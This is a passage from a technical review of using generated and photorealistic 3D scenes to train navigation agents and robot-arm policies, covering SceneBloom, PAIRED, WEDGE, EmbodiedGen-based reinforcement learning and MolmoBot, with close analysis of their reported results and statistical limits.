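They also examined 100 failures of the fine-tuned HSSD agent. In 33, it never explored the part of the home where the target was, often because it kept circling through the same area. In another 14, the target was on a different floor. Fewer failures came from recognition errors. The agent stopped at the wrong object in 19 cases, ignored a target in plain view in 13 and confused similar types, such as armchairs and sofas, in 6.

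### Photorealistic scenes

Better rendering also brings training closer to reality. *Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs instead of textured surfaces. People judged its images more realistic than HM3D's in 61.9% of paired comparisons.

Xia and colleagues trained agents to reach given coordinates, using 100 scenes and 50 million training steps per agent. Training on splatted scenes raised success in new splatted scenes from 61.3% to 70.7%, but lowered it in new HM3D scenes from 59.0% to 53.0%. Training on 50 scenes of each kind gave the best results on both, with 78.1% success in new splatted scenes and 61.8% in new HM3D scenes. The mixture seems to have helped more than photorealism alone, though the agent trained only on splatted scenes was still improving when training stopped.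 As with HSSD, the two sets show different buildings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rendering.

### SceneBloom: keeping relations while repairing positions

SceneBloom, a generator from October 2026, focuses on arranging furniture. Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) start from the observation that image generators have learned how people arrange rooms, but that their pictures are hard to turn into usable 3D scenes. Errors in estimated depth and size may make a reconstructed chair overlap its desk, and a program that simply pushes the two apart may leave the chair facing the wall.

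Their solution is to record which relations must survive before moving anything. The process has several steps:

1. A vision-language model divides the room into zones, such as a sleeping area and a work area, using floor plans of similar rooms as examples.
2. An image generator draws the furniture in each zone. Small add-ons, each trained on pictures of one 3D model, make it draw objects that are actually in the library.
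3. Other programs estimate each object's position, size and orientation from the picture.
4. The vision-language model looks at the picture again and lists the relations it shows.
5. A geometric program removes overlaps within each zone, fits the zones into the room as rigid blocks, and then turns or shifts individual objects to restore any relation it has broken.

The list from the fourth step is a "relation contract". For zone $j$, it has the form

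$$C_j = \{(u, r, v, \gamma)\}$$

where object $u$ has relation $r$ to an object or wall $v$, and $\gamma$ is the model's confidence. There are five possible relations: facing something, being aligned with it, standing beside it, staying near it, and having one's back to a wall. Only entries with $\gamma \ge 0.75$ guide the repair. The contract might require a chair to face the desk, for example, while leaving the exact distance open.

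Liu and colleagues tested the contract by running the same pictures through the program with and without it. Neither version left any collisions, but 37% of the listed relations were broken in the finished rooms without the contract and 4% with it. The contract worked less well when a language model wrote the object positions directly. It still restored most relations, but the share of objects in collisions rose from 0.7% to 2.0%, probably because those layouts were already more crowded.

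To compare whole rooms with real ones, Liu and colleagues describe each room by what stands around its main piece of furniture, at what distances and in which directions. In a bedroom, the main piece is the bed. They then calculate

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are generated rooms, $y$ and $y'$ are real ones, and $k$ is close to 1 for similar rooms and close to 0 for very different ones. SceneBloom's rooms scored 0.176 against MP3D and Holodeck's 0.251, while real rooms from other buildings scored about zero. SceneBloom was the closest of four generators, but its rooms were still easy to tell from real ones by this measure. The measure also ignores which way objects face, so it misses much of what the contract repairs.

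### Training a search policy in SceneBloom houses

Liu and colleagues compared four kinds of training houses: SceneBloom's own houses, HM3D scans, and two controls. "Randomized" houses have the same rooms and objects as SceneBloom's, but with the furniture in random positions. In "Agent-planned" houses, a language model chose the positions without seeing a picture.

The agent builds a map of the objects it has seen, and a small learned policy decides where to search next. Only this policy was trained in the houses. It received object labels from the simulator during training and from a separate detector, trained on photographs, during testing, so the agent did not need to learn what a sofa looks like from SceneBloom's library of just 192 models. This design isolates the effect of arrangement much better than the HSSD comparison does.

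The table shows success rates (%) over 1,000 episodes in 36 HM3D homes, each averaged over three training runs. An agent with an untrained policy succeeded in 29.7% of episodes.

| Training houses | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D scans | 33.7 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Randomized | 32.5 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Agent-planned | 34.0 | 34.1 | 34.4 |
| SceneBloom | 34.7 | 35.6 | 35.6 |

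SceneBloom had the highest success rate at every size, and tripling the number of houses added only about one point. Its average lead was 2.4 points over the randomized houses and 1.1 over the agent-planned ones. Random variation in the choice of episodes gives a single run's success rate a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparisons between policies are more precise than that because all of them were tested on the same episodes, but the 1.1-point lead is still uncertain.

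The randomized control shows that arrangement matters, but the agent may have benefited from more open floors rather than from learning where people put their furniture. Randomly placed furniture often blocks routes. In the 80-house sets, the largest connected area covered 98.4% of the walkable floor in SceneBloom's houses and 86.7% in the randomized ones, so training searches in the randomized houses were more often confined to part of a house. A control with randomly placed furniture that never blocks a route would show how much of the 2.4 points came from realistic positions and how much from open floors.

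The lead over real scans has a similar complication, because the two sets were not equally easy to learn from. When training on 80 houses, the agent ended 91.9% of episodes in SceneBloom's houses by declaring that it had arrived, compared with 75.0% in the scans. The difference remained when Liu and colleagues compared episodes with similar starting distances. Scans may resemble the test homes more closely but give an agent fewer completed searches to learn from early in training.

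### Wardrobes that hide the target

An agent that can already search may gain little from training in easy rooms. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained agent in 120 single rooms from each generator. They then tested it over 864 episodes in scanned homes, where it searched for types of object that had not been targets during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning in SceneBloom's rooms raised its success rate from 48.26% to 48.57%, or about three more successful episodes.

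These rooms were much easier to search than real homes. An agent that turned once on the spot would not have seen the target in 0.8% of SceneBloom's training episodes, compared with 58.9% of the real test episodes. Liu and colleagues therefore regenerated the rooms with an extra zone of tall wardrobes in the middle, which raised SceneBloom's share to 16.4%. They also removed test episodes with wrong labels, such as a mirror labelled as a picture, leaving 631 episodes.

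| Fine-tuning scenes | Success, all episodes (%) | Success, correctly labelled episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.26 | 49.45 |
| HM3D scans | 47.57 | 49.87 |
| Randomized | 48.15 | 49.71 |
| SceneBloom | 48.57 | 49.97 |
| Randomized with wardrobes | 48.34 | 50.45 |
| SceneBloom with wardrobes | 49.50 | 51.45 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that difficulty helps when it is part of a coherent layout. The ranking supports this, since the target was hidden slightly more often in the randomized rooms with wardrobes, yet those rooms helped less. But the best result is only 11 episodes better than no fine-tuning in the full set and about 13 better in the cleaned set. In the cleaned set, half of that gain also appeared with random furniture. Adding wardrobes also made the rooms only partly as difficult as real homes, so the experiment does not show how much fully matching that difficulty would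 help.

Difficulty also mattered in a test of humanoid robots. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) reports that adding generated obstacles to furnished rooms made the robots better at crossing 30 new rooms designed by artists.

### Choosing scenes for the agent that will train in them

If a beginner needs easy houses and an experienced agent needs hard ones, a generator could adjust its scenes as the agent learns. This idea comes from unsupervised environment design, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named and defined in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). A designer supplies an environment with free settings, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings based on what the current policy can do.

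Dennis and colleagues compared three ways of choosing. Domain randomisation picks settings at random and ignores the policy, as ProcTHOR does. Minimax training picks the settings in which the policy scores worst, which rewards the generator for walling in the goal so that nobody can reach it. Their own method, PAIRED, avoids this by training a second agent. For settings $\theta$, it estimates the first agent's regret as

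$$\mathrm{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

where $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ is the score of the agent in training and $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ is the score of the second agent. An impossible maze gives zero regret because both agents fail. If quick solutions earn more, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Once the first agent learns to solve it, the generator has to find something harder.

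They tested the agents in mazes designed by people. In one, Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, minimax agents in 10% and agents trained on random mazes in none. These mazes have corridors, which random placement of blocks almost never produces, so PAIRED may have less of an advantage over a house generator that already builds rooms and doors.

Later evidence is mixed. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs each. No method was among the best for every robot and type of terrain. On fairly easy new terrain, one robot, the Unitree Go1, succeeded 34.9% of the time after training on random terrain of full difficulty and 28.9% after training with PAIRED. Shrinking the random obstacles to a tenth of their size during training raised this to 61.6%,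 nearly as good as the best adaptive method. On kinds of terrain absent from training, however, the robot succeeded only 38.6% of the time after this easy training, compared with 45.8% after training that became harder as it succeeded. An easy start explained much of the benefit on familiar terrain, but adjusting the difficulty helped the robot handle unfamiliar terrain.

Regret is also hard to estimate in complex tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that current estimates often fail to identify the most difficult levels, and that this problem grows with the size of the environment.

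### From failed searches to new furniture positions

*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, February 2026) applied the idea to ProcTHOR houses, with language models in place of a trained generator. An agent searches a house for an object, and the system draws its path on a floor plan. One model uses the drawing to assess whether the search succeeded, what went wrong (such as passing too close to the furniture) and what kind of practice might help. A second model then selects one object and proposes how far to move and turn it, perhaps to narrow a passage.

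The system slides the object towards its new position in small steps and stops before it hits anything. It then redraws the floor plan and asks for the next change. In some trials, Yeo and colleagues also used the second model to check whether each change had the intended effect, because language models often misjudge the result of moving furniture. After several changes, the agent is supposed to train in the new house and start the loop again.

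Yeo and colleagues used a pretrained SPOC agent and left training in the altered houses, along with comparisons to other methods, for future work. They show an example with narrower passages and judge it more realistic than a house with randomly moved objects. Their proof of concept shows that language models can turn a record of an agent's path into plausible changes to a house, but it provides no evidence that an agent learns more from those changes than from new random houses.

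The second model's instructions also differ from the stated goal. Formally, the best change to a house is the one that most improves the agent's performance in other houses. In practice, the model is told to make the house harder, which is closer to minimax training. It must not block doorways completely, but the collision check does not test whether the agent can still reach its target. Some of the resulting houses could therefore be hard without being useful.

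In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (October 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained agents in scenes chosen for their difficulty. Their system, WEDGE, gives a language model 15 successful and 15 failed searches and asks for measurable features that might explain the difference, such as the share of the route that the agent must walk before the target comes into view. WEDGE keeps a feature only if it predicts success over a larger set of searches. It then moves the target, changes the starting point or generates a new layout to produce more episodes of the difficult kind.

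WEDGE also filters out episodes that are too hard to be useful. The agent attempts each new episode five times and trains only on those it completes two or three times. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three agents and found that they had different weaknesses. In ProcTHOR, each agent improved more than it did with the same amount of training on random or merely difficult episodes. Two also improved in HM3D scans: Uni-NaVid, which had originally trained in them, and Gemini, a general-purpose model. Neither had learned to navigate from generated houses alone, so their gains do not show that better-chosen generated houses can replace experience of real ones.

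## One to 100 generated scenes: a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up objects, varying the number of generated training scenes from one to 100. Success in unseen scenes rose from 53.2% with one training scene to 77.9% with 50. However, each additional scene brought new objects as well as a new background, so these results don't show that varied layouts caused the improvement.

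### From a sentence to a scene

The pipeline starts with a task such as "put the pen in the pen holder". OpenAI's GPT-4o turns this into a scene graph, which lists the robot, the background, the piece of furniture where the task takes place, the objects to handle, and some distractors, along with how they relate to each other. In this example, the pen and the holder are on the furniture, with a notebook as a distractor.

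A generator called EmbodiedGen then builds the scene. For each object, it produces a picture from a text description, cuts the object out and converts it into a 3D model. A vision-language model estimates the object's real size, mass and friction, as Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026). EmbodiedGen places the furniture first and then the objects on it, starting with the largest. It avoids positions where objects would overlap and keeps the objects the robot will handle within its reach. Finally, it lets everything settle under simulated gravity.

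During generation, GPT-4o rejects pictures that don't match the description, 3D models with missing or broken parts, and physically implausible scenes. Producing an acceptable object took 1.37 attempts on average. People who inspected the finished scenes found 85% usable without changes. Most of the others had objects of the wrong size or in a bad starting position, which were usually easy to correct.

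Generating a scene took about 47 minutes on one graphics card, or about two minutes with objects from an existing library. The 100 scenes contain 100 backgrounds and 516 object models, or about five new models per scene. ProcTHOR's houses, by contrast, all share one fixed object library.

### Practice with a success-only reward

The arm's starting policy was a version of $\pi_0$ trained by imitation on BridgeV2, a public collection of real-robot recordings. More than 70% of the recordings show a robot picking something up and putting it somewhere else. The policy receives one camera image, the instruction and the gripper's position. It initially succeeded in 9.7% of attempts in the generated scenes.

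Choi and colleagues improved the starting policy by reinforcement learning, with 192 simulated environments running in parallel. The policy received a reward only when the object touched its destination and no longer touched the table or the robot. Coming close earned no reward, so this approach depends on a starting policy that already succeeds sometimes. Training took five days on eight graphics cards.

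In every run, the simulator placed objects at random within a 20 by 30 centimetre area, facing any direction. It also shifted the camera by up to 5 centimetres along each axis and varied the lighting and the arm's starting pose. This domain randomisation applied even with only one training scene. Several LIBERO policies reached for stored coordinates after researchers moved the objects. A policy that did so here would therefore have failed in its own training scene.

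### Better transfer and worse training success

To test the effect of the number of scenes, Choi and colleagues split the 100 scenes at random into two halves. They trained policies on the first 1, 3, 10, 25 or 50 scenes of one half and tested them in all 50 scenes of the other, with 100 attempts per scene. They did this for three different splits. The table gives the average success rates in percent. Its last two columns show how much of each reduction in the generalisation gap from the row above is due to higher success in unseen scenes, and how much to lower success in training scenes.

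| Training scenes | Success, training scenes | Success, unseen scenes | Gap (points) | Reduction from better unseen success | Reduction from worse training success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 53.2 | 41.1 | – | – |
| 3 | 88.7 | 61.3 | 27.4 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 72.4 | 14.6 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 |

When the number of training scenes rose from one to 50, the gap between performance in training scenes and in unseen scenes shrank by 38.5 points. Better performance in unseen scenes accounts for 24.7 of these points, and worse performance in training scenes accounts for the other 13.8, about a third of the reduction.

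From 3 to 10 scenes, the gap shrank almost entirely because transfer improved. From 25 to 50, it more than halved, but success in unseen scenes rose by only 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs. Judging by the gap alone would therefore overstate the benefit of the added 25 scenes.

The first training scene made the largest difference. Practising in it raised success in unseen scenes by 43.6 points, from 9.6% to 53.2%, while the next 49 scenes added 24.7 points. Because the policy had seen only one background, it probably improved by learning what all the scenes have in common, such as how simulated images look and how to close this particular gripper around a small object.

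CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to reduce the gap to one or two points, while this arm came close to that with 50 scenes. The arm had the advantages of starting with a policy that had already learned from real images and movements, and of having the objects randomly rearranged at each attempt.

Choi and colleagues also trained three policies on all 100 scenes, and these succeeded in an average of 78.9% of attempts in those scenes. The 79.8% in the paper's abstract comes from one of the better runs. The policies trained on 50 scenes averaged 79.2% across the same 100 scenes, although half were new to them. With 50 training scenes, having practised in a scene gave a policy almost no advantage there.

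### Three test sets from other sources

All of these unseen scenes came from EmbodiedGen, so Choi and colleagues also tested the policies on three sets of manually constructed scenes. The first has three tabletop scenes from SimplerEnv, an existing simulated benchmark. The second has 18 scenes with scans of real objects, such as a hammer and a shoe, and the third has 25 scenes with objects from a different 3D generator, Hunyuan3D-2.1.

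They also trained a policy on the three SimplerEnv scenes for comparison. The table shows success rates in percent, with the number of training scenes in brackets in the last column.

| Test scenes | No reinforcement learning | 3 hand-made scenes | 1 generated scene | 3 generated scenes | 10 generated scenes | More generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen EmbodiedGen | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 72.4 | 77.9 (50) |
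| SimplerEnv | 23.7 | 96.7 (training scenes) | 36.1 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 (100) |
| Scanned objects | 12.1 | 35.2 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 59.3 | 62.7 (25) |
| Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects | 10.2 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 58.2 | 63.3 (50) |

Training on more generated scenes improved success on all three outside test sets, so the policies had learned more than the peculiarities of one generator. But with 25 to 50 training scenes, success was about 15 points lower on the scanned and Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects than in unseen EmbodiedGen scenes. These two test sets may be harder, though the starting policy did slightly better on them. Also, 18 of the 25 scanned models and 48 of the 100 Hunyuan3D-2.1 models are kinds of objects that never appear in the 100 generated scenes.

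The policy trained on the hand-made scenes overfitted, succeeding in 96.7% of attempts in those scenes but only 35% to 38% in others. The fairest comparison with generated scenes uses the two test sets with scanned and Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects, because neither policy had trained on scenes from those sources. On these sets, the policy trained on three generated scenes beat the one trained on three hand-made scenes by 13.6 and 11.6 percentage points. Even training on one generated scene gave better results than training on three hand-made ones.

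This does not mean that generated scenes are generally better than hand-made ones. Choi and colleagues removed the background image from the SimplerEnv scenes so that they could move the camera, which probably left those scenes plainer than the generated ones. The hand-made result also appears to come from a single training run. Three hand-made scenes chosen to have different backgrounds and objects might have done as well as three generated ones.

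### What came with each new scene

Choi and colleagues define scene diversity as variety in backgrounds and object models, and both changed whenever they added a scene. Object positions varied in all conditions, even with one scene. Comparing results across numbers of scenes therefore does not measure the effect of varying object positions, the part of the layout that matters most for a tabletop arm.

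New scenes also brought new kinds of object and new instructions. An arm that trains in one scene may practise only with a carrot and a plate, while one that trains in 50 also handles spoons, cups and markers, so it is more likely to have practised on something like the test object. Seventeen of the commands appear twice in the list of 100 scenes, including "cucumber" to "basket" and "marker" to "round container". If the scenes were split at random into two halves of 50, about eight or nine of the unseen scenes would on average repeat a command from the training half, with newly generated object models. On the ladder of tests, the unseen scenes combine a new style with new object instances, often of a familiar kind.

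In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of adding scenes and adding objects separately. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ by reinforcement learning to pick up household objects in simulated homes from MolmoSpaces. In one series of runs, they used a single object and added scenes, which differ mainly in appearance. In another, they added objects, each of which appeared in only one scene. They tested the policies on eight unseen scenes and eight unseen objects.

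Adding scenes improved success in unseen scenes, but even with 16 scenes, the policy hardly did better on unseen objects than before training. Adding objects improved success in unseen scenes and on unseen objects. Korniak and colleagues conclude that a policy needs practice with varied grasps to learn new ones, but learns more easily to cope with a new room. If the same holds for Choi and colleagues' arm, the new object models probably contributed a large share of its improvement, and new backgrounds alone would have helped less on the scanned objects.

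Their results also suggest that what the arm learns about grasping depends on an object's shape. In their larger experiments, which increased scenes and objects together, the arm succeeded substantially more often with forks and knives once the training objects included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. The same training method left its success rate with wine bottles well below the starting level. The arm had learned a rule for picking up long, flat things, and applying it to bottles may have hurt its performance.

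Training on a single task made Korniak and colleagues' policy worse on unseen objects, whereas Choi and colleagues' arm improved greatly after practising in one scene. This may be because Korniak and colleagues' policy started with a success rate of about 30% on its training tasks, so its success rate could fall further than that of Choi and colleagues' policy, which started at about 10%. The training methods and amounts of practice also differed.

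Every task in Choi and colleagues' scenes consisted of grasping a rigid object and putting it on or in another. The gripper opens to 74 millimetres, so they automatically shrank any object too large for it. A policy that can grasp and place unfamiliar mugs and markers has learned an interaction rule, but the rule has been demonstrated only on small, rigid objects that fit between two fingers. Choi and colleagues leave objects with moving parts for future work, partly because EmbodiedGen could not yet generate them reliably.

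It is also unclear how much the arm relied on the instruction in simulation, because each generated scene came with only one command. In an unseen kitchen with a carrot, a plate, a knife and a cutting board, putting the carrot on the plate is a reasonable guess even without the instruction. Choi and colleagues do not report testing the arm in the same scene with a command about the knife instead.

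### Why the gains levelled off

Choi and colleagues attribute the levelling-off after 25 to 50 scenes partly to their fixed computing budget. Every run had the same total amount of practice, so a policy trained on 50 scenes practised in each one only a fiftieth as much as a policy trained on a single scene. They suggest that increasing practice in proportion to the number of scenes could prevent the decline in training success, but this would have taken too much computing to try.

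The results in EmbodiedGen scenes fit this explanation. With 50 training scenes, the gap was only 2.6 points, so success in unseen scenes could rise much further only if success in training scenes rose too. Harder scenes are unlikely to explain the lower training success, because Choi and colleagues chose the scenes at random, so larger sets should be no harder on average.

Too little practice may be only part of the reason. Learning many tasks may also be harder for a single policy than learning one. Korniak and colleagues collected the same number of attempts for every task, however many tasks there were, and policies trained on many tasks still did slightly worse on those tasks than specialists trained on one each. But they did not increase the number of training updates in proportion, so too little training per task could still explain the gap.

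The fixed budget explains less of the results on the outside tests. On the scanned and Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects, the gap was still 17 to 22 points with 25 to 50 training scenes, which left plenty of room for more variety to help. But training on 100 scenes slightly lowered success on the scanned objects and made little difference on the Hunyuan3D-2.1 objects. Either the policies had too little practice to benefit from the extra scenes, or adding more of EmbodiedGen's scenes does little to improve performance on such objects. Training on 100 scenes with several times as much practice would help distinguish these explanations. On SimplerEnv, success was highest with 100 training scenes, but that test set has only three scenes and its results varied widely between runs.

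The figure of 25 to 50 scenes is therefore a poor guide for other projects. *MolmoBot* found a nearly flat curve over much larger numbers of environments. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), by contrast, success under new camera perspectives rose from 27% with 100 static training environments to 43% with 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. Handling a new camera angle may require more variety than handling a new background.

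### Twelve scenes on a real table

Choi and colleagues also tested one of the policies trained on 100 scenes, along with the starting policy, on a real arm with a single webcam. They ran each policy 10 times in each of 12 tabletop scenes, for a total of 240 trials. The test was zero-shot, although both policies had learned from BridgeV2's real recordings. The table shows percentages of trials, and a trial can include both kinds of error.

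| Result | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped and lifted the object | 45.0 | 88.3 |
| Completed the task | 21.7 | 75.0 |
| Failed with an execution error, such as a missed grasp | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Failed with a task error, such as taking the wrong object | 18.3 | 6.7 |

The trained policy did better in all 12 scenes, and the overall difference is about ten times its standard error, so chance does not plausibly explain it. Most of the improvement came from more reliable handling, as the starting policy often missed its grasp or dropped the object. With a screwdriver, which did not appear in the generated scenes, success rose from zero to five trials out of ten.

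The real trials also provide some evidence that the arm follows instructions. In one scene, it had to put a white eraser on a mug, with a blue pen nearby as a distractor. In another, it had to move the blue pen, and the white eraser was a distractor. The trained policy succeeded in seven of ten trials in each scene, so it wasn't just choosing the same object every time. The scenes also differed in their other objects, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changed only the instruction would provide.

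This comparison shows that reinforcement learning in 100 generated scenes improves a real robot. It doesn't show that the robot needed 100 scenes, because Choi and colleagues did not run a policy trained on a single scene on the real arm. In simulation, training on one scene produced nearly two thirds of the improvement in unseen scenes. The same could be true on a real table, where missed grasps caused many of the early failures. A one-scene policy could also do much worse there, because every real background and object would be new to it.

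## MolmoBot: more environments with little effect

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, success in unseen scenes rose by almost 25 points as the number of generated training scenes grew from one to 50. The Allen Institute for AI ran a similar test with far more scenes for MolmoBot, its family of robot policies, and found that adding environments had little effect. The most likely explanation for the difference is that most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen scenes. But the experiments also differed in whether new scenes included new objects, and MolmoBot's real-world tests were too small to detect a moderate gain.

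### MolmoSpaces: 232,000 scenes for a physical gripper

MolmoBot's training scenes come from *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 232,000 indoor scenes, most of them from existing generators. It has 120 hand-made rooms from AI2-THOR, 12,000 ProcTHOR houses, and 110,000 rule-generated scenes with a larger object library. Another 110,000 come from an extended version of Holodeck, the language-model generator, and include museums and cat cafes. The one remaining scene is a replica of a real kitchen.

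Many of these scenes come from simulators in which a robot, such as SPOC's, could pick things up without grasping them. Kim and colleagues converted the scenes for physics engines in which a gripper must hold an object by contact and friction. They let each scene settle for about 20 simulated seconds and removed objects that kept jittering or overlapped with others. They also pushed loose objects upwards to check that they rose at least 5 centimetres, and moved doors and drawers through their full range. Moving parts failed most often. In the scenes designed by a language model, 65.2% passed, compared with at least 93.7% in the other large sets.

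The collection also includes 42 million stable grasps for 48,000 objects. A program can use these to produce demonstrations of picking things up without a person guiding the arm.

### A planner that makes its own demonstrations

*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how the developers produced 1.7 million demonstrations this way. Each one goes through the same steps:

1. The program loads a scene and keeps its layout and furniture.
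2. It inserts the objects that the task requires, in random positions within the robot's reach.
3. It randomises the lighting, surface textures, friction, cameras and starting pose of the robot.
4. A planner ranks the stored grasps for the target object. It discards those that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach, and takes the best one left.
5. The robot carries out the plan with small errors added to its movements. If it misses or drops the object, it starts again, and after more than three retries the program discards the episode.

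The retries are useful because a policy trained only on perfect grasps has no example of what to do after a bad one. The developers therefore sampled the retries three times as often during training.

The full set contains 5,704 hours of robot experience in 94,200 environments, with 11,400 object models to pick up. Producing it took about 6,500 GPU hours, and each demonstration cost one or two US cents. Most demonstrations show a fixed arm picking up objects and putting them down, and some show a wheeled robot opening doors and drawers.

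The main policy builds on Molmo2, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives current images and images from about half a second earlier, from one camera on the wrist and another beside the workspace. The developers froze the vision encoder, which turns images into features, to preserve what it had learned from ordinary images and to stop it from adapting to quirks of the simulator.

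### 120 trials on real tables

The developers tested the policy on a real Franka arm in four rooms, with ten tasks per room and three attempts at each. A typical instruction was to put a banana in a brown bowl. In the bedroom, the objects lay on a bed instead of a table, and the office was at a different institution.

MolmoBot was trained without real robot data. Its competitors, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, were trained on more than 10,000 hours of real recordings and then on DROID, a dataset recorded with the same type of arm. MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same architecture as $\pi_0$ but was trained on MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations. The table shows success rates in percent.

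| Room | MolmoBot | MolmoBot-Pi0 | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90 | 60 | 27 | 3 |
| Kitchen | 70 | 53 | 63 | 20 |
| Bedroom | 87 | 23 | 10 | 0 |
| Office | 70 | 50 | 57 | 13 |
| All 120 trials | 79.2 | 46.7 | 39.2 | 9.2 |

MolmoBot's 40-point lead over $\pi_{0.5}$ is far too large to be chance and is strong evidence that a policy can learn to handle real objects from generated scenes alone. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from better handling. DROID's recordings mostly show the arm from over its shoulder, and only the kitchen tests used a camera in that position. In the kitchen, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 19. In the other three rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 74 of 90 trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 28. Much of the lead may therefore come from training with randomly placed cameras, although the rooms also differed in other ways.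 In the two kitchen tasks with all the objects on the table at once, MolmoBot failed every time, while $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in four of six attempts.

MolmoBot-Pi0 and $\pi_0$ have the same architecture, but MolmoBot-Pi0 succeeded in 56 of 120 trials (46.7%, or 46.5% in the paper's main text) and $\pi_0$ in only 11, so the simulated data and accompanying training made a large difference. The developers conclude that data also explains MolmoBot's lead over $\pi_{0.5}$. The evidence for this is weaker, because MolmoBot-Pi0 beat $\pi_{0.5}$ by only nine trials, which could easily be chance. MolmoBot, which used a different model with the same simulated data, scored 32.5 percentage points higher than MolmoBot-Pi0, so the choice of model and how it was trained also mattered a great deal.

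Training in so many environments did not prepare the policy for every new scene. The developers put a DROID-style arm into LIBERO's Object suite, where policies trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations score about 98%. A version of MolmoBot that sees only the current image succeeded in 8% of attempts. Removing the distracting objects raised its success rate to 36.6%, ranging from 2% for the butter to 78% for the chocolate pudding. This large improvement suggests that part of the difficulty was probably recognising particular grocery products.

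### Three kinds of variety

To find out which kind of variety mattered, the developers trained this single-image version from scratch on specially built datasets of up to 50,000 demonstrations. These policies learned only to pick up objects, and processed about 6% as many training examples as the full policy. The developers tested them in new simulated houses with new objects, and on a real arm in the workroom with six objects and five attempts at each.

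In the first experiment, success rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 10,000 to 25,000 and 50,000, especially on the real arm. The demonstrations all came from the same 5,000 environments, but each had its own object, position, lighting and camera view. According to the paper, the pool held 12,400 kinds of object, but MolmoSpaces has only about 2,800 categories, so the number probably refers to individual models. If so, 10,000 demonstrations could not have included every model, and the larger datasets also added variety in objects. That variety may be why extra demonstrations helped here, while thousands of extra demonstrations with one toy eggplant made Hollis and colleagues' real robot perform worse.

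The second experiment kept demonstrations at 50,000 and increased the object classes from 10 to 100. Success kept improving in simulation but soon levelled off on the real arm. The developers suggest that a few classes contain enough different shapes to learn grasping from, because picking up an object requires little knowledge of what it is. The policies also did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar classes, which the developers attribute to the pretrained vision-language model. However, only two of the six real objects, an apple and a screwdriver, were certain to come from unfamiliar classes. The experiment also does not show that ten individual objects would be enough, because each class can contain many object models.

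In the third experiment, the developers varied the number of environments, again with 50,000 demonstrations in total. They expected an improvement but found little change in simulation or on the real arm. They suggest that variety in shapes and movements may matter more than variety in appearance, or that the pretrained vision encoder may already cope with unfamiliar rooms. Another possible reason is that each environment has several rooms, so even a modest number of environments contains many different workspaces. They add that a trend might appear with fewer environments than they tested.

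### How little 30 trials can show

Each real-world result in these experiments rests on 30 trials. If a policy succeeds in 18 of them, the best estimate of its success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. The lower limit $p_L$ is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=18}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{30-k}=0.025$$

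The upper limit comes from the same calculation for 18 or fewer successes.

With intervals this wide, a flat curve is weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose adding environments raised the true success rate from 53% to 78%, about as much as adding scenes did for Choi and colleagues. With 30 trials per policy, the difference between two policies would fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance almost half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller improvement, from 60% to 75%, the developers would have needed about 150 trials per policy.

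All the real trials also took place in one workroom. Training in more environments should mainly help a policy cope with unusual rooms, and this one may not be unusual. Thirty attempts there show more about the objects than about how the policy would do in other rooms.

The simulated test is more informative because it covers many new houses. The paper gives its size as 200 episodes in one place and 1,000 in others, so the margin of error would be about 7 or 3 points, respectively. Kim and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.96 between policies' scores in MolmoSpaces and their success on real robots. The flat curve in simulation is therefore fairly good evidence that any effect was small over the range tested.

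### Why another house may not help an arm

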